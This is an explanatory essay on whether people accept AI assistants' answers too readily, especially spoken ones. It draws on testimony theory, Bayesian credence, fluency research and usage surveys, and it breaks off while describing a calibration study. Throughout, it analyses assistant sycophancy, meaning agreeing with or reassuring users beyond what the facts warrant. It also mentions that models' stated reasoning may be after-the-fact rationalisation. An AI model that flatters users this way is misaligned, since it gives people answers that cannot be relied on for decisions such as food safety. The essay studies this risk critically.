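# AI Assistants, Mental Shortcuts and Belief: Do People Accept the Answers They Want to Hear, and Does Voice Make It Worse?

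## What would it mean for truth to become malleable?

AI assistants are computer programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Someone who uses one instead of a search engine no longer compares sources herself, because the assistant acts as an *AI intermediary*, a system that stands between a person and the sources and gives her one composed answer. Suppose someone making dinner notices that her potatoes have turned green and asks her smart speaker whether green potatoes are dangerous. The speaker replies that they are fine once peeled. It names no source, and she continues cooking without asking for one.

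This is not alarming, because the answer may be good enough and skimming two web pages with wet hands might not have served her better. But she now holds a belief about food safety and could not say where it came from. Some writers fear that truth becomes malleable when people form enough beliefs this way. That phrase covers several quite different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

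### Four things the claim can mean

Malleable truth can mean that the facts change, that a person's wishes shape what she believes, that different people get different answers to the same question, or that a society loses its shared way of settling disputes.

Most facts stay the same whatever an AI assistant says or people believe. The amount of solanine in a green potato, the toxin that makes it risky to eat, does not depend on what the speaker replies or what the cook believes. Some facts do depend on belief, such as whether a bank can pay its depositors the morning after a rumour, but many people have to change their minds first, and the interesting question is how that happens. AI can also change the written record. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, cite an estimate that AI wrote some or all of about 9% of US news articles. This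 is serious because it affects what people can find out about the world, though it does not change the facts themselves.

Beliefs that bend to wishes are more ordinary. The cook is hungry and wants the potatoes to be safe. If she accepts the answer for that reason, and would have questioned a warning, her wish has shaped her belief. But wishes and prior opinions can conflict. She may hope the potatoes are safe while suspecting they are not, and an assistant that agreed with her suspicion would be telling her what she already thinks but does not want to hear.

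Assistants can give people different answers depending on how they phrase a question, whether or not those answers change what anyone believes. One neighbour asks how poisonous green potatoes are and gets a warning, while another asks whether one little green potato could really hurt anybody and gets reassurance, and neither knows what the other was told.

The most ambitious of the four claims is that people lose a common way to settle disputes. Bailey (2025), in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, argues that an assistant which combines several perspectives into one answer reduces people's exposure to disagreement and leaves them with fewer shared reference points for argument. As debate moves from public venues into private chats, she expects people to become worse at collectively correcting errors. The Strategist's *Protecting truth in the era of AI mediation*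 goes further and describes a collapse of any shared infrastructure for establishing facts. Its example is users of the social network X bringing the AI model Grok into political arguments, where one side posts the answer in triumph and the other accuses Grok of bias.

These are arguments rather than measurements. The article in The Strategist cites about 370,000 Grok conversations that search engines had indexed, but acknowledges that they may not be representative. It also says that users often leave such quarrels more entrenched, but gives no data on what they believed before and after. The example doesn't fit well with the worry about credulous users either, because in the quarrels the article describes, Grok gives a mainstream answer with citations and the people it contradicts refuse to believe it. A society could lose a trusted way to settle disputes like this even if no assistant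 flattered anyone. Conversely, if an assistant gave everyone the same wrong answer about potatoes, people would still agree with each other, but their beliefs would be less accurate.

Experiments can test the claim about personal belief fairly directly. Researchers ask people how sure they are of something, let some of them talk with an assistant, then ask everyone again. The people who don't talk to any AI serve as a *no-chat control*. To test for diverging answers, researchers can put the same question to the same model with different opinions attached and compare the responses, without human participants. The claim about society is much harder to test, because there is no comparable society without chatbots to serve as a control, and any change would take years and have many causes. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, accordingly treat risks to individuals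 and risks to societies separately. They warn that poorly aligned systems could cause what they call "epistemic drift", but say that well-calibrated ones could improve collective decisions.

Surveys can at least show how often people bring their disputes to an assistant. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) found that 8% of US adults reported using chatbots for information about that year's elections. Of those, 71% did so to check things they had heard or read elsewhere. So roughly 6% of adults were using a chatbot to fact-check election information. That is a small group, and checking a rumour suggests that they care whether it is true.

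### How a voice-first assistant produces an answer

People use a *voice-first multimodal assistant* mainly by speaking and listening. It may also take in images from a camera, and it shows little or no text. A *modality* is the form in which a message arrives, such as text, speech or image. There are several steps between the question and the answer, and the user loses something at each.

First the device has to capture the question. Sweezy (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time* that voice conversation in ChatGPT originally used a chain of three models: one transcribed the speech, another wrote a reply to the transcript, and a third read the reply aloud. The transcript doesn't record tone, so a frightened question and an idle one look alike. On a device without a screen, users also can't see the transcript and may never learn that the machine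 misheard them. Later systems replaced the chain with a single model that processes sound directly. If the device has a camera, the model also receives an image. The cook could hold up the potato, but a picture shows its colour and not its solanine content, and she would not learn how much the answer depended on the picture.

The language model comes next. It is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations, and its developers have trained it further to give answers people rate highly. It can reply using only its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. When it does, the answer doesn't come from any particular page that the user can go back to. It therefore lacks *provenance*, which here means what the user is told about where a piece of information comes from.

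The model may instead search the web. In GPT-Live, the voice system that OpenAI brought to ChatGPT in July 2026, the model that talks passes questions that need searching or careful reasoning to a second model (GPT-5.5 at launch), according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time*. It keeps the conversation going in the meantime, with the occasional "mhmm". OpenAI sells a similar setup to other developers. Its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* describes a voice model that delegates deeper reasoning and actions to whatever models and tools a developer pairs with it.

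A search might turn up one page that advises cutting away the green parts of a potato and another that advises throwing the whole potato out. The cook hears a single recommendation and does not learn that the pages disagreed, who published them, or when. Bailey contrasts this with a page of links, which prompts the searcher to open several and weigh them. Many searchers presumably read only the top result, so the assistant removes a chance to compare pages that not everyone would have used.

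Finally, the system speaks its answers. Speech has no headings, bold warnings or links, and it is gone once the user has heard it. She can ask the system to repeat a sentence, but she cannot reread it to check whether it said "peeled" or "peeled and boiled". Naming sources aloud is also clumsy. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (Seymour, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) describes conveying the source and accuracy of information succinctly by speech as a significant challenge. Only three of the 117 papers it reviewed dealt mainly with misinformation, and all of that research predates the current assistants. The problem persists with newer assistants. *OpenAI GPT-Live Brings Search Into ChatGPT Voice* (Southern, 2026) noted that OpenAI's announcement did not explain how spoken answers would cite their sources. Whether people believe a sentence more readily because they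 heard it is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

Spoken answers used to be considerably worse than typed ones, but handing the work to a stronger model has closed much of the gap. The Decoder reports that GPT-Live-1, at its highest reasoning setting, scores 84.2% on GPQA, a test of scientific reasoning, compared with 45.3% for the previous voice mode. On BrowseComp, which tests web search, it scores 75.2%, compared with 0.7%. Users have more reason to trust spoken answers than they did a year ago, but checking those answers on the spot is hardly any easier.

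People who use voice assistants sometimes have a screen as well. ChatGPT's voice mode can display cards for things like weather and share prices. EMARKETER, a market research firm, reports in its *FAQ on voice AI*, which was written with the help of AI tools, that 89.2% of voice-assistant users reach their assistant by smartphone. Most people who ask aloud could therefore look something up. Smart speakers show the problem most clearly, but they are probably not the most common case.

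### How many people use these assistants, and for what

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) provides good figures on chatbot use in general, from a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. Roughly four in ten used them to search for information, and 13% used them for news. Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so many people get information through AI without opening a chatbot. About a third owned a smart speaker. Medical advice is perhaps the category closest to the green potato example, and 21% of men and 19% of women used chatbots for it, according to Pew Research Center's *The Gender Gap in AI* (2026).

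Voice appears more prominently in Russian data. CNews' *Как россияне пользуются сервисами с ИИ?* (2026) reports an online survey of internet users that HSE University in Moscow ran between June and August. Of those surveyed, 58% used voice assistants, and 52% let AI search for them instead of following links themselves. Voice assistants here include the older kind built into phones and speakers, so the 58% does not measure how many people talk with a large language model.

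Worldwide totals are available only from the companies. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн*, which relays a Bloomberg report of December 2026. Southern put the number of people using ChatGPT's voice and dictation features at 150 million a week in July. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a second-hand summary of an interview with an OpenAI product lead, gives 250 million for November. Storyboard18's *97% Amazon devices compatible with Alexa+ as company pushes AI assistant adoption* (2026) reports that Amazon has sold more than 600 million devices, 97% of which can run its new assistant, Alexa+. Actual use is lower. A month after the general US release, an Amazon executive spoke only of "tens of millions" of members in Modern Retail's *Amazon says customers make three times more purchases on Alexa+*.

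These numbers show that the audience is large and growing, but none of them isolates cases like the cook's, in which someone asks a factual question aloud and accepts the answer unchecked. OpenAI's voice figure includes dictation, where a person speaks the question but may well read the answer, and Amazon's includes people who want music or a shopping list.

### Belief and evidence

To tell whether someone's belief has bent, one needs a standard for how far it should have moved. A few terms make that possible.

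*Credence* is how strongly a person believes a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. *Calibration* is how closely someone's confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated person gives many claims a credence of 0.8, about 80% of those claims are true. An assistant that sounds certain about everything but is right two times in three is badly calibrated, and so is a user who assumes it is always right.

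Since the cook cannot test a potato for solanine, she may fall back on a *heuristic*, a mental shortcut for judging something by an easily noticed cue instead of by the evidence. The cue might be a prompt reply in a fluent voice. Bailey thinks many readers treat fluency as a stand-in for truth. *Sycophancy* is the assistant's tendency to agree with, favour or flatter the user beyond what the facts warrant. The two can occur separately, since an assistant can be fluent and wrong without flattering the user, or flatter the user in a halting voice.

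The standard for how far a belief should move is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. A credence of 0.4 that the potatoes are safe corresponds to odds of 0.4 to 0.6. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the speaker answers "safe" for 90% of foods that are in fact safe and for 30% of foods that are not. Then the likelihood ratio of a "safe" answer is 0.9/0.3 = 3, and the cook should reason as follows:

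(0.4/0.6) × (0.9/0.3) = 2

Odds of 2 to 1 are a credence of about 0.67, so on these numbers she should move from 0.4 to 0.67 after hearing a single sentence.

Now suppose the speaker can tell from her phrasing that she hopes for a yes, and would have answered "safe" 90% of the time whether or not the food was safe. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the answer gives her no evidence and her credence should stay at 0.4. If it rises to 0.67 anyway, her belief is malleable in the sense that her credence has moved further than the likelihood ratio warrants. She hears the same sentence whether or not the speaker is responding to her hopes. To tell the two cases apart, she would need to know how the speaker answers when the food is dangerous and the person asking hopes it is safe.

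## When is it reasonable to believe an AI assistant?

Suppose a smart speaker tells a cook that her green potatoes are fine once peeled. She does not know how often it reassures people who hope that dangerous food is safe. But she does not know how often her doctor is wrong either, and she would be foolish to believe nothing her doctor told her. People take most of what they know on someone else's word. Philosophers disagree about what makes that reasonable, and their accounts lead to different conclusions about whether the cook should believe the speaker.

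### Taking an assistant's word

Philosophers use *testimony* for anything one person learns from another's say-so. On the reductionist view, which goes back to David Hume, a listener needs her own reasons to think the speaker is likely to be right. Those reasons usually come from past experience. The cook's device has set timers, converted ounces and told her when to take an umbrella, and she could check all of that within a day. But that record is little evidence that the device is right about solanine. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, point out that one simple interface covers everything from reminders to medical advice, which leaves users unsure how reliable the system is at each task. A strict reductionist would say the cook has good reason to believe the device about ounces but hardly any to believe it about potatoes.

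Critics usually object that reductionism is too demanding. Children learn to count from other people long before they can assess anyone's record, and adults seldom assess one either. Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, held that people may accept what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt, which later philosophers call a default entitlement. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, describes the two attitudes as "Innocent until proven guilty" and "Demonstrate your innocence". She defends the first by starting from self-trust. People can't show that their own eyes and memory are reliable without using them, so they have to trust their faculties without proof. Other people have the same kind of faculties, so it would be inconsistent to trust only one's own. The mere fact that someone else believes a claim therefore gives a listener some reason to believe it,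 though other reasons may easily outweigh it.

This argument does not easily apply to an assistant. A language model has learned from text written by people with ordinary eyes and memories, but it does not share those faculties, so the cook cannot extend her trust in herself to it on the ground that they are alike. She might be entitled to trust it for another reason, perhaps because relying on her devices has mostly gone well, but that is nearly a reductionist reason.

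Even on a generous default view, a listener is no longer entitled to simply believe what she is told once she has a reason to doubt it. Someone who has read that assistants tend to agree with their users has such a reason, at least when her question shows which answer she hopes for. Someone who has not read this is still entitled to believe the assistant and may reasonably believe a worthless answer, because the default view assesses how the listener behaves rather than how good her source is.

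The assurance view, which Richard Moran has defended, focuses on the teller instead. A person who tells the cook that the potatoes are fine takes responsibility for that being true, and if the cook gets sick from eating them, the cook has a complaint against her. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis reach a similar point from the literature on trust. They take from the philosopher Richard Holton the idea that trusting someone involves a readiness to feel betrayed, and from Katherine Hawley the idea that it involves expecting the other person to honour a commitment. An AI system cannot be under an obligation in this sense, so Stamatiou and Karakonstantis conclude that people can rely on a voice assistant but not, strictly speaking, trust it.

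The company behind the assistant could vouch for its answers. The same paper opens with a news report of an American couple who sued Google, saying that Google Maps had led them into a neighbourhood where attackers injured and robbed them. They evidently thought that somebody had owed them a safer route. But companies commonly warn that their assistants make mistakes, which is close to the opposite of vouching. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, suggests that such warnings settle responsibility formally while people rely on the answers as before. On the assurance view, then, the cook gets a sentence that sounds like an assurance but that nobody vouches for. Hedged answers would be more candid, but nobody would be vouching for them either.

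### Reading it like an instrument

The cook believes a kitchen thermometer because its reading depends on the temperature of the meat, and she doesn't expect it to vouch for that reading. If she treated the assistant's answers as readings too, the puzzles about obligation would go away, and it would be clear that she needs to know how the answers vary with the facts.

Assistants are harder to check than most instruments, though. A thermometer measures one quantity, and its maker can test it against boiling water. An assistant produces sentences about any subject, and most subjects have no comparable test. Its answers also depend on how the user words the question. The preprint *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* contrasts this with telescopes and calculators, whose results do not change to suit the user's wishes. The comparison with a mirror goes too far if it means that assistants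 only reflect their users. In the quarrels on X, Grok contradicts people who hoped it would support them. The preprint also acknowledges that a user who probes and challenges an assistant can get answers that correct her.

Some philosophers think a new category would help. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) discusses quasi-testimony, the idea that devices can assert things under some conditions even though people and machines remain different. Ori Freiman has since proposed a third kind of belief, *technology-based belief*, in which the source is not a person, as with an instrument, but the content arrives as a sentence in ordinary language, as with testimony. This category is attractive because one can examine both the claim and the technical process that produced it without pretending that the machine has intentions.

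In a later paper, Freiman (2024) calls the output itself "AI-testimony" and gives three conditions for it. The output has to state something, the system has to generate and deliver it with no other human directly involved, and the listener has to experience it as similar to what a human would say. The answer about the potatoes meets all three, and a natural voice helps with the last. A system that made up its answers would meet them too, so the conditions establish what sort of belief the cook has, but not whether she ought to have it.

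Shun Iizuka's *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) finds problems with the instrument category and argues that testimony alone doesn't cover everything people do with conversational AI. It proposes that we stop classifying the resulting beliefs by the machine's properties. That seems sensible, since two people can hear the same answer and use it differently. One acts on it and starts cooking, while the other takes it as a hint that the peel matters and looks it up.

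### Letting an authority decide

The cook may simply think the assistant knows more about food than she does. An *epistemic authority* is someone in a better position than oneself to get at the truth on some subject. Zagzebski models her account of it on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Her central claim, the pre-emption thesis, is that an authority's belief gives one a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces one's other reasons rather than adding to them. A person is justified in treating the authority's belief this way when she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the matter out herself. In a second version of the justification, she judges that a belief taken from the authority is more likely to survive her later reflection than one she works out herself.

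Replacing all one's reasons sounds servile, but there is a decent arithmetical case for it. Suppose the cook is right about 60% of yes-or-no questions on food safety, an adviser is right about 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 42% of questions:

(0.9 × 0.4) + (0.1 × 0.6) = 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42

When the cook and the adviser disagree, the adviser is right six times out of seven. If the cook overrides the adviser whenever she feels strongly, she will mostly replace right answers with wrong ones, unless her strong opinions are far more accurate than her ordinary ones. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) sets out this "track-record" argument and applies it to AI systems that outperform people.

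The calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the cook's. Sycophancy breaks that assumption. If an assistant tends to go wrong by agreeing with her, its agreement is weaker evidence than the 90% suggests, and its disagreement is stronger evidence. Christoph Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* that pre-emption gives especially bad results when the authority and the other person already share a belief, perhaps for the same reasons. A sycophantic assistant regularly creates this situation by repeating the user's opinion back to her. If she then follows pre-emption, she discards whatever reasons she had and holds the opinion on the assistant's word alone. Jäger prefers a "Socratic" authority who also helps people assess their own reasons. For example, if a cook planned to boil her potatoes for longer, an assistant could explain that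 boiling destroys little solanine.

Zagzebski's theory in *Epistemic Authority* includes another condition, that the reason to believe an authority does not depend on what the authority believes. If the authority had believed the opposite, one would have had reason to believe the opposite. The cook can ask herself whether she would have accepted "throw them out" as readily as "fine once peeled". If so, she is deferring. If she would have asked again in different words, she is using the device as an excuse to do what she meant to do anyway.

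Scholars disagree about whether an AI can be an authority. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) argues that language models cannot be epistemic authorities because they cannot take responsibility or be accountable. *Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, 2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise and allows them at most a weak authority in some contexts. Lange, by contrast, sees reason to reject definitions that require an authority to have beliefs, because some AI systems already seem to serve as authorities.

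Much of this dispute is about the word "authority". The cook could accept all of Mizrahi's argument and still ask whether she would be right more often if she deferred. Lange is cautious on that question. He thinks few current systems will easily qualify, and that the closest are narrow tools, such as medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation. He also thinks AI strengthens the standard objections to pre-emption, because impressive statistics can make a system look infallible and users may assume it has already taken their own reasons into account.

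Lange therefore prefers a *total evidence* view, on which an AI's output is one reason to weigh with the others. The cook in the earlier example started with a credence of 0.4 and moved to 0.67 on a likelihood ratio of 3. If half of all the foods people ask about are safe, three quarters of that assistant's "safe" answers are true, and someone who pre-empted would adopt 0.75 and drop the 0.4. The cook loses little by doing that if her 0.4 was a vague unease, but she should keep it if it came from seeing how green the potatoes were, since the device could not see them.

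In practice, Lange's rule is to defer to a recognised AI authority unless the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system, there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Despite its name, this looks a lot like pre-emption with exceptions. The cook also lacks most of the information she would need to apply it. She gets a single composed answer, so she can't see whether the sources disagree, and she can't detect systematic bias from one reply. She can use the last exception, because she can examine the potato herself. The first exception is a problem for every user, because if nobody has validated a general assistant on food safety, nobody following the rule can defer to it on that subject.

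### Choosing an expert when there is only one

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson who cannot judge a subject herself can decide which of the rival experts is more credible. He proposed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives for his own view and against his rival's, how many other experts agree with each, how people able to assess expertise rate them (including through formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

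Comparing rival arguments and counting how many sources agree is little help when the assistant is the only source. The cook could ask it to argue the other side, but the same system would then be making both arguments, and she would not learn how either stood up to a real opponent. Asking a second assistant is better, though it isn't as independent as a second doctor. Marchal and colleagues warn that agents with overlapping training data and similar objectives may come to frame problems and weigh evidence in the same ways.

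Goldman saw the same difficulty with people. If a guru's followers repeat whatever he says, true or not, their agreement adds no evidence to his own statement. Goldman calls such a follower a *non-discriminating reflector*. A completely sycophantic assistant would be a non-discriminating reflector of the person asking, so its agreement would give her no reason to be more confident.

She can still apply the other tests, though she has to do most of the checking before she is in the kitchen. Published evaluations and measured error rates for spoken answers can serve as credentials. But a good score on GPQA shows how a system handles neutrally worded exam questions, which are not the kind she is asking. It is also hard to accept that a commercial assistant has no conflicts of interest, although Lange suggests that AI systems are free of the social and economic pressures that create them for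 human experts. Marchal and colleagues observe that the industry is moving towards business models that depend on keeping users, and that developers may be drawn to short-term measures of satisfaction.

Track records are the most reliable evidence. In Goldman's example, a novice cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but she can see whether the eclipse happens when predicted. The cook can likewise test the assistant with questions whose answers she already knows or will soon find out. If she asks only about true claims that she already believes, an assistant that flatters her will do well, so she also needs questions where the answer she would like is wrong.

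### Would the answer have been different?

We ask such questions to find out whether an answer is *sensitive*, meaning that the assistant would not have given it if the claim were false. Robert Nozick made a similar condition famous in the theory of knowledge. Someone who looks at a stopped clock at the right moment gets a true belief about the time, but the clock would have shown the same time an hour later. Similarly, an assistant that calls every food safe is right about the safe ones, but it would have called them safe even if they weren't.

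Sensitivity comes in degrees, and the probability of a yes when the claim is false measures how far an answer lacks it. Suppose the cook has a credence of 0.5 that her potatoes are safe, which is odds of 1 to 1. One assistant says yes with probability 0.9 if a food is safe and 0.2 if it is not. After a yes, her odds are:

(0.5/0.5) × (0.9/0.2) = 4.5

That is a credence of 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. Now suppose that her wording gives away her hope, and that the assistant's answers respond to it. It says yes with probability 0.95 if the food is safe and 0.8 if it is not. Then her odds are:

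(0.5/0.5) × (0.95/0.8) ≈ 1.19

Her credence should be about 0.54, hardly more than before she asked, because the swayed assistant so often says yes when the food is unsafe. On safe food it is slightly better than the other assistant, saying yes 95% of the time instead of 90%, so anyone who tried both on safe food alone would prefer it.

A no from the swayed assistant is a different matter. The likelihood ratio is then 0.05/0.2, or 0.25, and her credence should fall from 0.5 to 0.2. Criticism from an adviser who usually flatters is worth listening to. A person who accepts the welcome answer and argues with the unwelcome one has this backwards. (These figures are for a single answer. Repeated agreement over a conversation is harder to assess, because the later answers may depend on the earlier ones.)

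AI assistants are not alone in flattering people. An estate agent, for example, will usually say it is a good time to buy. Most factual questions also leave little room for flattery, since few people hope for a particular answer about the capital of Mongolia. This makes a large difference to the calculation. Suppose nine answers in ten come from an assistant behaving like the first and one in ten from an assistant behaving like the second, and the cook doesn't know which she is getting. The probability of a yes is then 0.905 if the food is safe and 0.26 if it is not. Her credence should go to 0.78, only slightly less than the 0.82 it would otherwise reach.

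But she often has some idea which kind of answer she is getting, because she knows what she was hoping for and how she put the question. If assistants give swayed answers mainly when the user's wishes show, 0.54 is the relevant figure for those questions, and a good average over all questions does not help her. She also has some protection against human flatterers. She knows that the estate agent earns a commission and that her friend hates to disappoint people, and she can hear either of them hesitate. Lange notes that AI systems do not show the hesitation and self-doubt that help people notice when an authority is failing.

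The comparison does not always favour people. Marchal and colleagues suggest that an agent could check a doctor's or broker's advice for conflicts of interest and propose questions to ask. Someone with a pushy financial adviser might benefit from consulting an assistant, even a rather agreeable one. Only measurement can settle how large the gap between 0.2 and 0.8 really is, and for which questions.

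### What a trustworthy assistant would have to do

Marchal and colleagues have also proposed requirements for developers to set for "epistemic AI agents", which they define as systems that pursue epistemic goals without sustained human input and actively shape the information environment around them. A device that answers one question about potatoes barely fits the first half of that definition, but the requirements still apply to it reasonably well. The proposal avoids the dispute over whether machines have beliefs because it requires only that a system reliably track the truth.

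The first requirement is that developers can show the agent is competent. It should be able to tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and to explain why a debate exists. It should also keep up with events. If it learns there is a new pope, for example, it should be able to revise what it says about the Catholic Church's views on certain issues.

The second is falsifiability. When asked, the agent should be able to explain how it reached a conclusion, which tools it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence and what conditions would make the conclusion no longer hold. Stating those conditions would work well in speech. "Fine once peeled, unless the green goes deeper than the skin" takes only a couple of seconds longer to say and gives the cook something to check. Explaining the reasoning is harder. Current models can write out steps that look like reasoning, but Marchal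 and colleagues acknowledge that these may be plausible rationalisations of an answer the model reached in some other way. They also cite research in which people relied too much on a system simply because it gave an explanation.

The third requirement is what they call epistemically virtuous behaviour, which includes truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge and readiness to revise. They do not think current models meet this requirement yet, because the models tend to be overconfident and do not look for evidence against their own answers. They list flattery among the risks and suggest that evaluators ask whether an agent respectfully challenged false assumptions in a user's prompt. This is close to a test of sensitivity, and evaluators could make it exact by putting the same false claims to a system in neutral and in hopeful wording and comparing how often it agrees.

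Marchal and colleagues want safeguards around AI agents, including signed records of who produced a piece of content and with what tools, and visual markers that distinguish claims based on scientific consensus from those assembled from blogs. They concede that the records show who generated something, not whether it is true. A smart speaker can't display visual markers, so someone would have to devise a spoken equivalent.

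They also expect users to resist some of this. A person who wants an answer may find extra context irrelevant or pedantic, and the cook, with wet hands and a pan heating up, probably would. As one way forward, they consider a marketplace where people choose between models with different approaches, backed by independent tests of competence and falsifiability. That would help people who already want an assistant that disagrees with them. It would do less for people who prefer one that agrees, although the difference between 0.82 and 0.54 matters most for them.

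## What shortcuts do people use to judge an answer?

Few people test an assistant or look up its error rates before asking it a question. A cook who asks about potatoes while standing at the stove has only the answer to go by. It comes at once, in good grammar and a pleasant voice, and she has no obvious reason to suspect a machine of lying. Any of these features might make her more likely to believe the answer. Researchers have studied most of them, though much of the older work is about websites and recordings.

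### What the technology suggests

The best-known catalogue of such cues, *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008), predates today's assistants. Sundar argued that people judge online information largely by features of the technology that delivers it, often without realizing it. When a technology offers some capability, users notice a cue connected with it. The cue brings to mind a rule of thumb, which they use to judge how credible the content is. For example, a shop's website invites visitors to chat live with an agent. The invitation makes them think of good service, and they conclude that the information on the site must be good too.

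The name stands for modality, agency, interactivity and navigability. Agency here means who or what the user takes to be the source. Interactivity is the user's ability to act on the system and get a response. Navigability is how the system helps her find her way around, such as with a ranked list of results.

Modality can trigger the *realism heuristic*, the rule that things resembling the real world are more trustworthy than descriptions of it, which is why people say that pictures cannot lie. The rule suggests that people should trust audio and video more than text, but Sundar cites several studies in which college-age participants rated text, with or without pictures, above both. He suspects that text reminded them of newspapers, which they associated with stricter editing. The model alone is therefore not enough to predict whether speaking an answer makes it more believable.

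Agency can trigger the *machine heuristic*, the rule that a machine has no ideology and must therefore be objective. Sundar and Clifford Nass gave participants identical news stories, but told them that the stories had been selected by news editors, the computer, other users or the participants themselves. Participants rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the computer, rather than editors, had chosen them. They liked the choices of other users best, which Sundar attributes to a bandwagon heuristic. In an interview with Project Information Literacy, he cautioned that the machine heuristic is not always appropriate. The heuristic also concerns only bias, and the cook's speaker may give a wrong answer about potatoes even if it is unbiased.

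Human characteristics such as speech lead people to treat a device as if it were a person. Sundar expects this sense of *social presence* to help with emotional content and the machine heuristic to help with objective content. He also thinks a humanlike appearance weakens the machine heuristic. If he is right, a very natural voice could make an assistant somewhat less credible on plain facts.

Many navigability cues disappear when an assistant speaks. Google News, one of Sundar's examples, shows readers how recent a story is and which outlet it came from. Readers can use those cues to learn something about how the story was produced. Without them, a listener has to judge a spoken answer mostly by its delivery.

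The model is more useful as a list of shortcuts than as a source of predictions, because it can explain almost any result afterwards. A new modality may gain credibility because it seems cool or novel, or lose it because it seems gimmicky, distracting or intrusive. Sundar accepts that a single feature can convey many cues. He says a heuristic operates only when the person notices the cue, the heuristic comes readily to mind, and it is relevant to the judgment. He also points out that people sometimes apply heuristics deliberately while thinking hard.

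### Easy to follow, easy to believe

*Processing fluency* is the ease with which someone takes in information. Gersema (2018), in *The quality of audio influences whether you believe what you hear*, describes two experiments by Eryn Newman and Norbert Schwarz that varied fluency by changing the sound quality but not the content. In one, 97 people watched short clips of a physics talk and an engineering talk from conferences, one with good sound and the other with poor sound. When a talk was hard to hear, viewers thought it was worse, the speaker less intelligent and less likeable, and the research less important. In the other, 99 people heard radio interviews with a geneticist and a physicist, and again found the scientists and their work less credible when the sound was poor.

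Schwarz's explanation is that people treat ease as a sign that a claim is familiar and has no logical problems, and treat any difficulty as a sign that something is wrong. His earlier research found that people distrust eBay sellers whose names are hard to pronounce. Newman has found that people believe a claim more readily when it comes with a photo, even an irrelevant one, which matters for assistants that show a picture beside the answer.

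The audio experiments compare clear speech with unclear speech, so they do not show that clear speech is more convincing than print. They do suggest why it matters that AI systems don't hesitate the way an unsure person does. A speech system will usually pronounce a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one, so its delivery gives the listener no reason to doubt the answer.

Repetition also makes claims easier to process. In 1977 the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate plausible statements on several occasions, weeks apart. Repeated statements gained credibility whether they were true or false. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*, and many explain it by fluency, meaning that people mistake the ease of processing a claim for evidence that it is true. If the cook asks her speaker about potatoes again next month and hears the same reply,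 the claim will probably feel better established, even though a second reply from the same system is not independent evidence.

### When a shortcut is sound

A cue is worth using if it correlates with accuracy. Suppose the cook hears 100 statements from people and 100 from an assistant, and three quarters of each set are true. Only the people ever hesitate.

| Source and delivery | Statements | True | False |
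|---|---|---|---|
| People, fluent | 70 | 63 | 7 |
| People, halting | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Assistant, fluent | 100 | 75 | 25 |

A listener who believes people when they speak fluently and disbelieves them when they speak haltingly correctly judges 63 true statements and 18 false ones, 81 in all. If she believed everything, she would be right about 75, so the shortcut gives her six more correct judgments with hardly any effort.

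With the assistant, the same rule tells her to believe everything, and she gets 75. She does no worse than if she had ignored fluency, but the cue no longer helps her. The likelihood ratios show why. People are fluent in 63 of their 75 true statements and 7 of their 25 false ones:

(63/75) / (7/25) = 0.84/0.28 = 3

All of the assistant's statements are fluent, whether true or false, so fluency doesn't help people tell which are true.

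She may also become overconfident. When people speak fluently, 90% of their statements are true. If she has learned this from conversation and applies it to the assistant, she will be 90% confident in its statements when she should be only 75% confident.

It can still be reasonable to believe an assistant. If 95 of its 100 statements were true, believing them all would give her 95 correct verdicts, more than the 81 she got when she used a good cue to judge people's statements. But fluency would not help her pick out the five false ones. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes roughly this situation, in which obvious errors are easy to catch but polished wrong answers get past users. Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist quoted there, calls the systems "plausibility engines".

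### Confident wording and long explanations

Unlike the assistant in the example, real assistants have some internal indication of which answers are unreliable. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers before it produces one, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the information in those probabilities reaches users. The paper later appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence (UC Irvine, 2025).

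The researchers used multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. They recruited 301 people in the United States and showed each person 40 questions with the model's answer. In the first experiment, the model explained its answer in its usual way, and participants estimated the probability that the answer was right.

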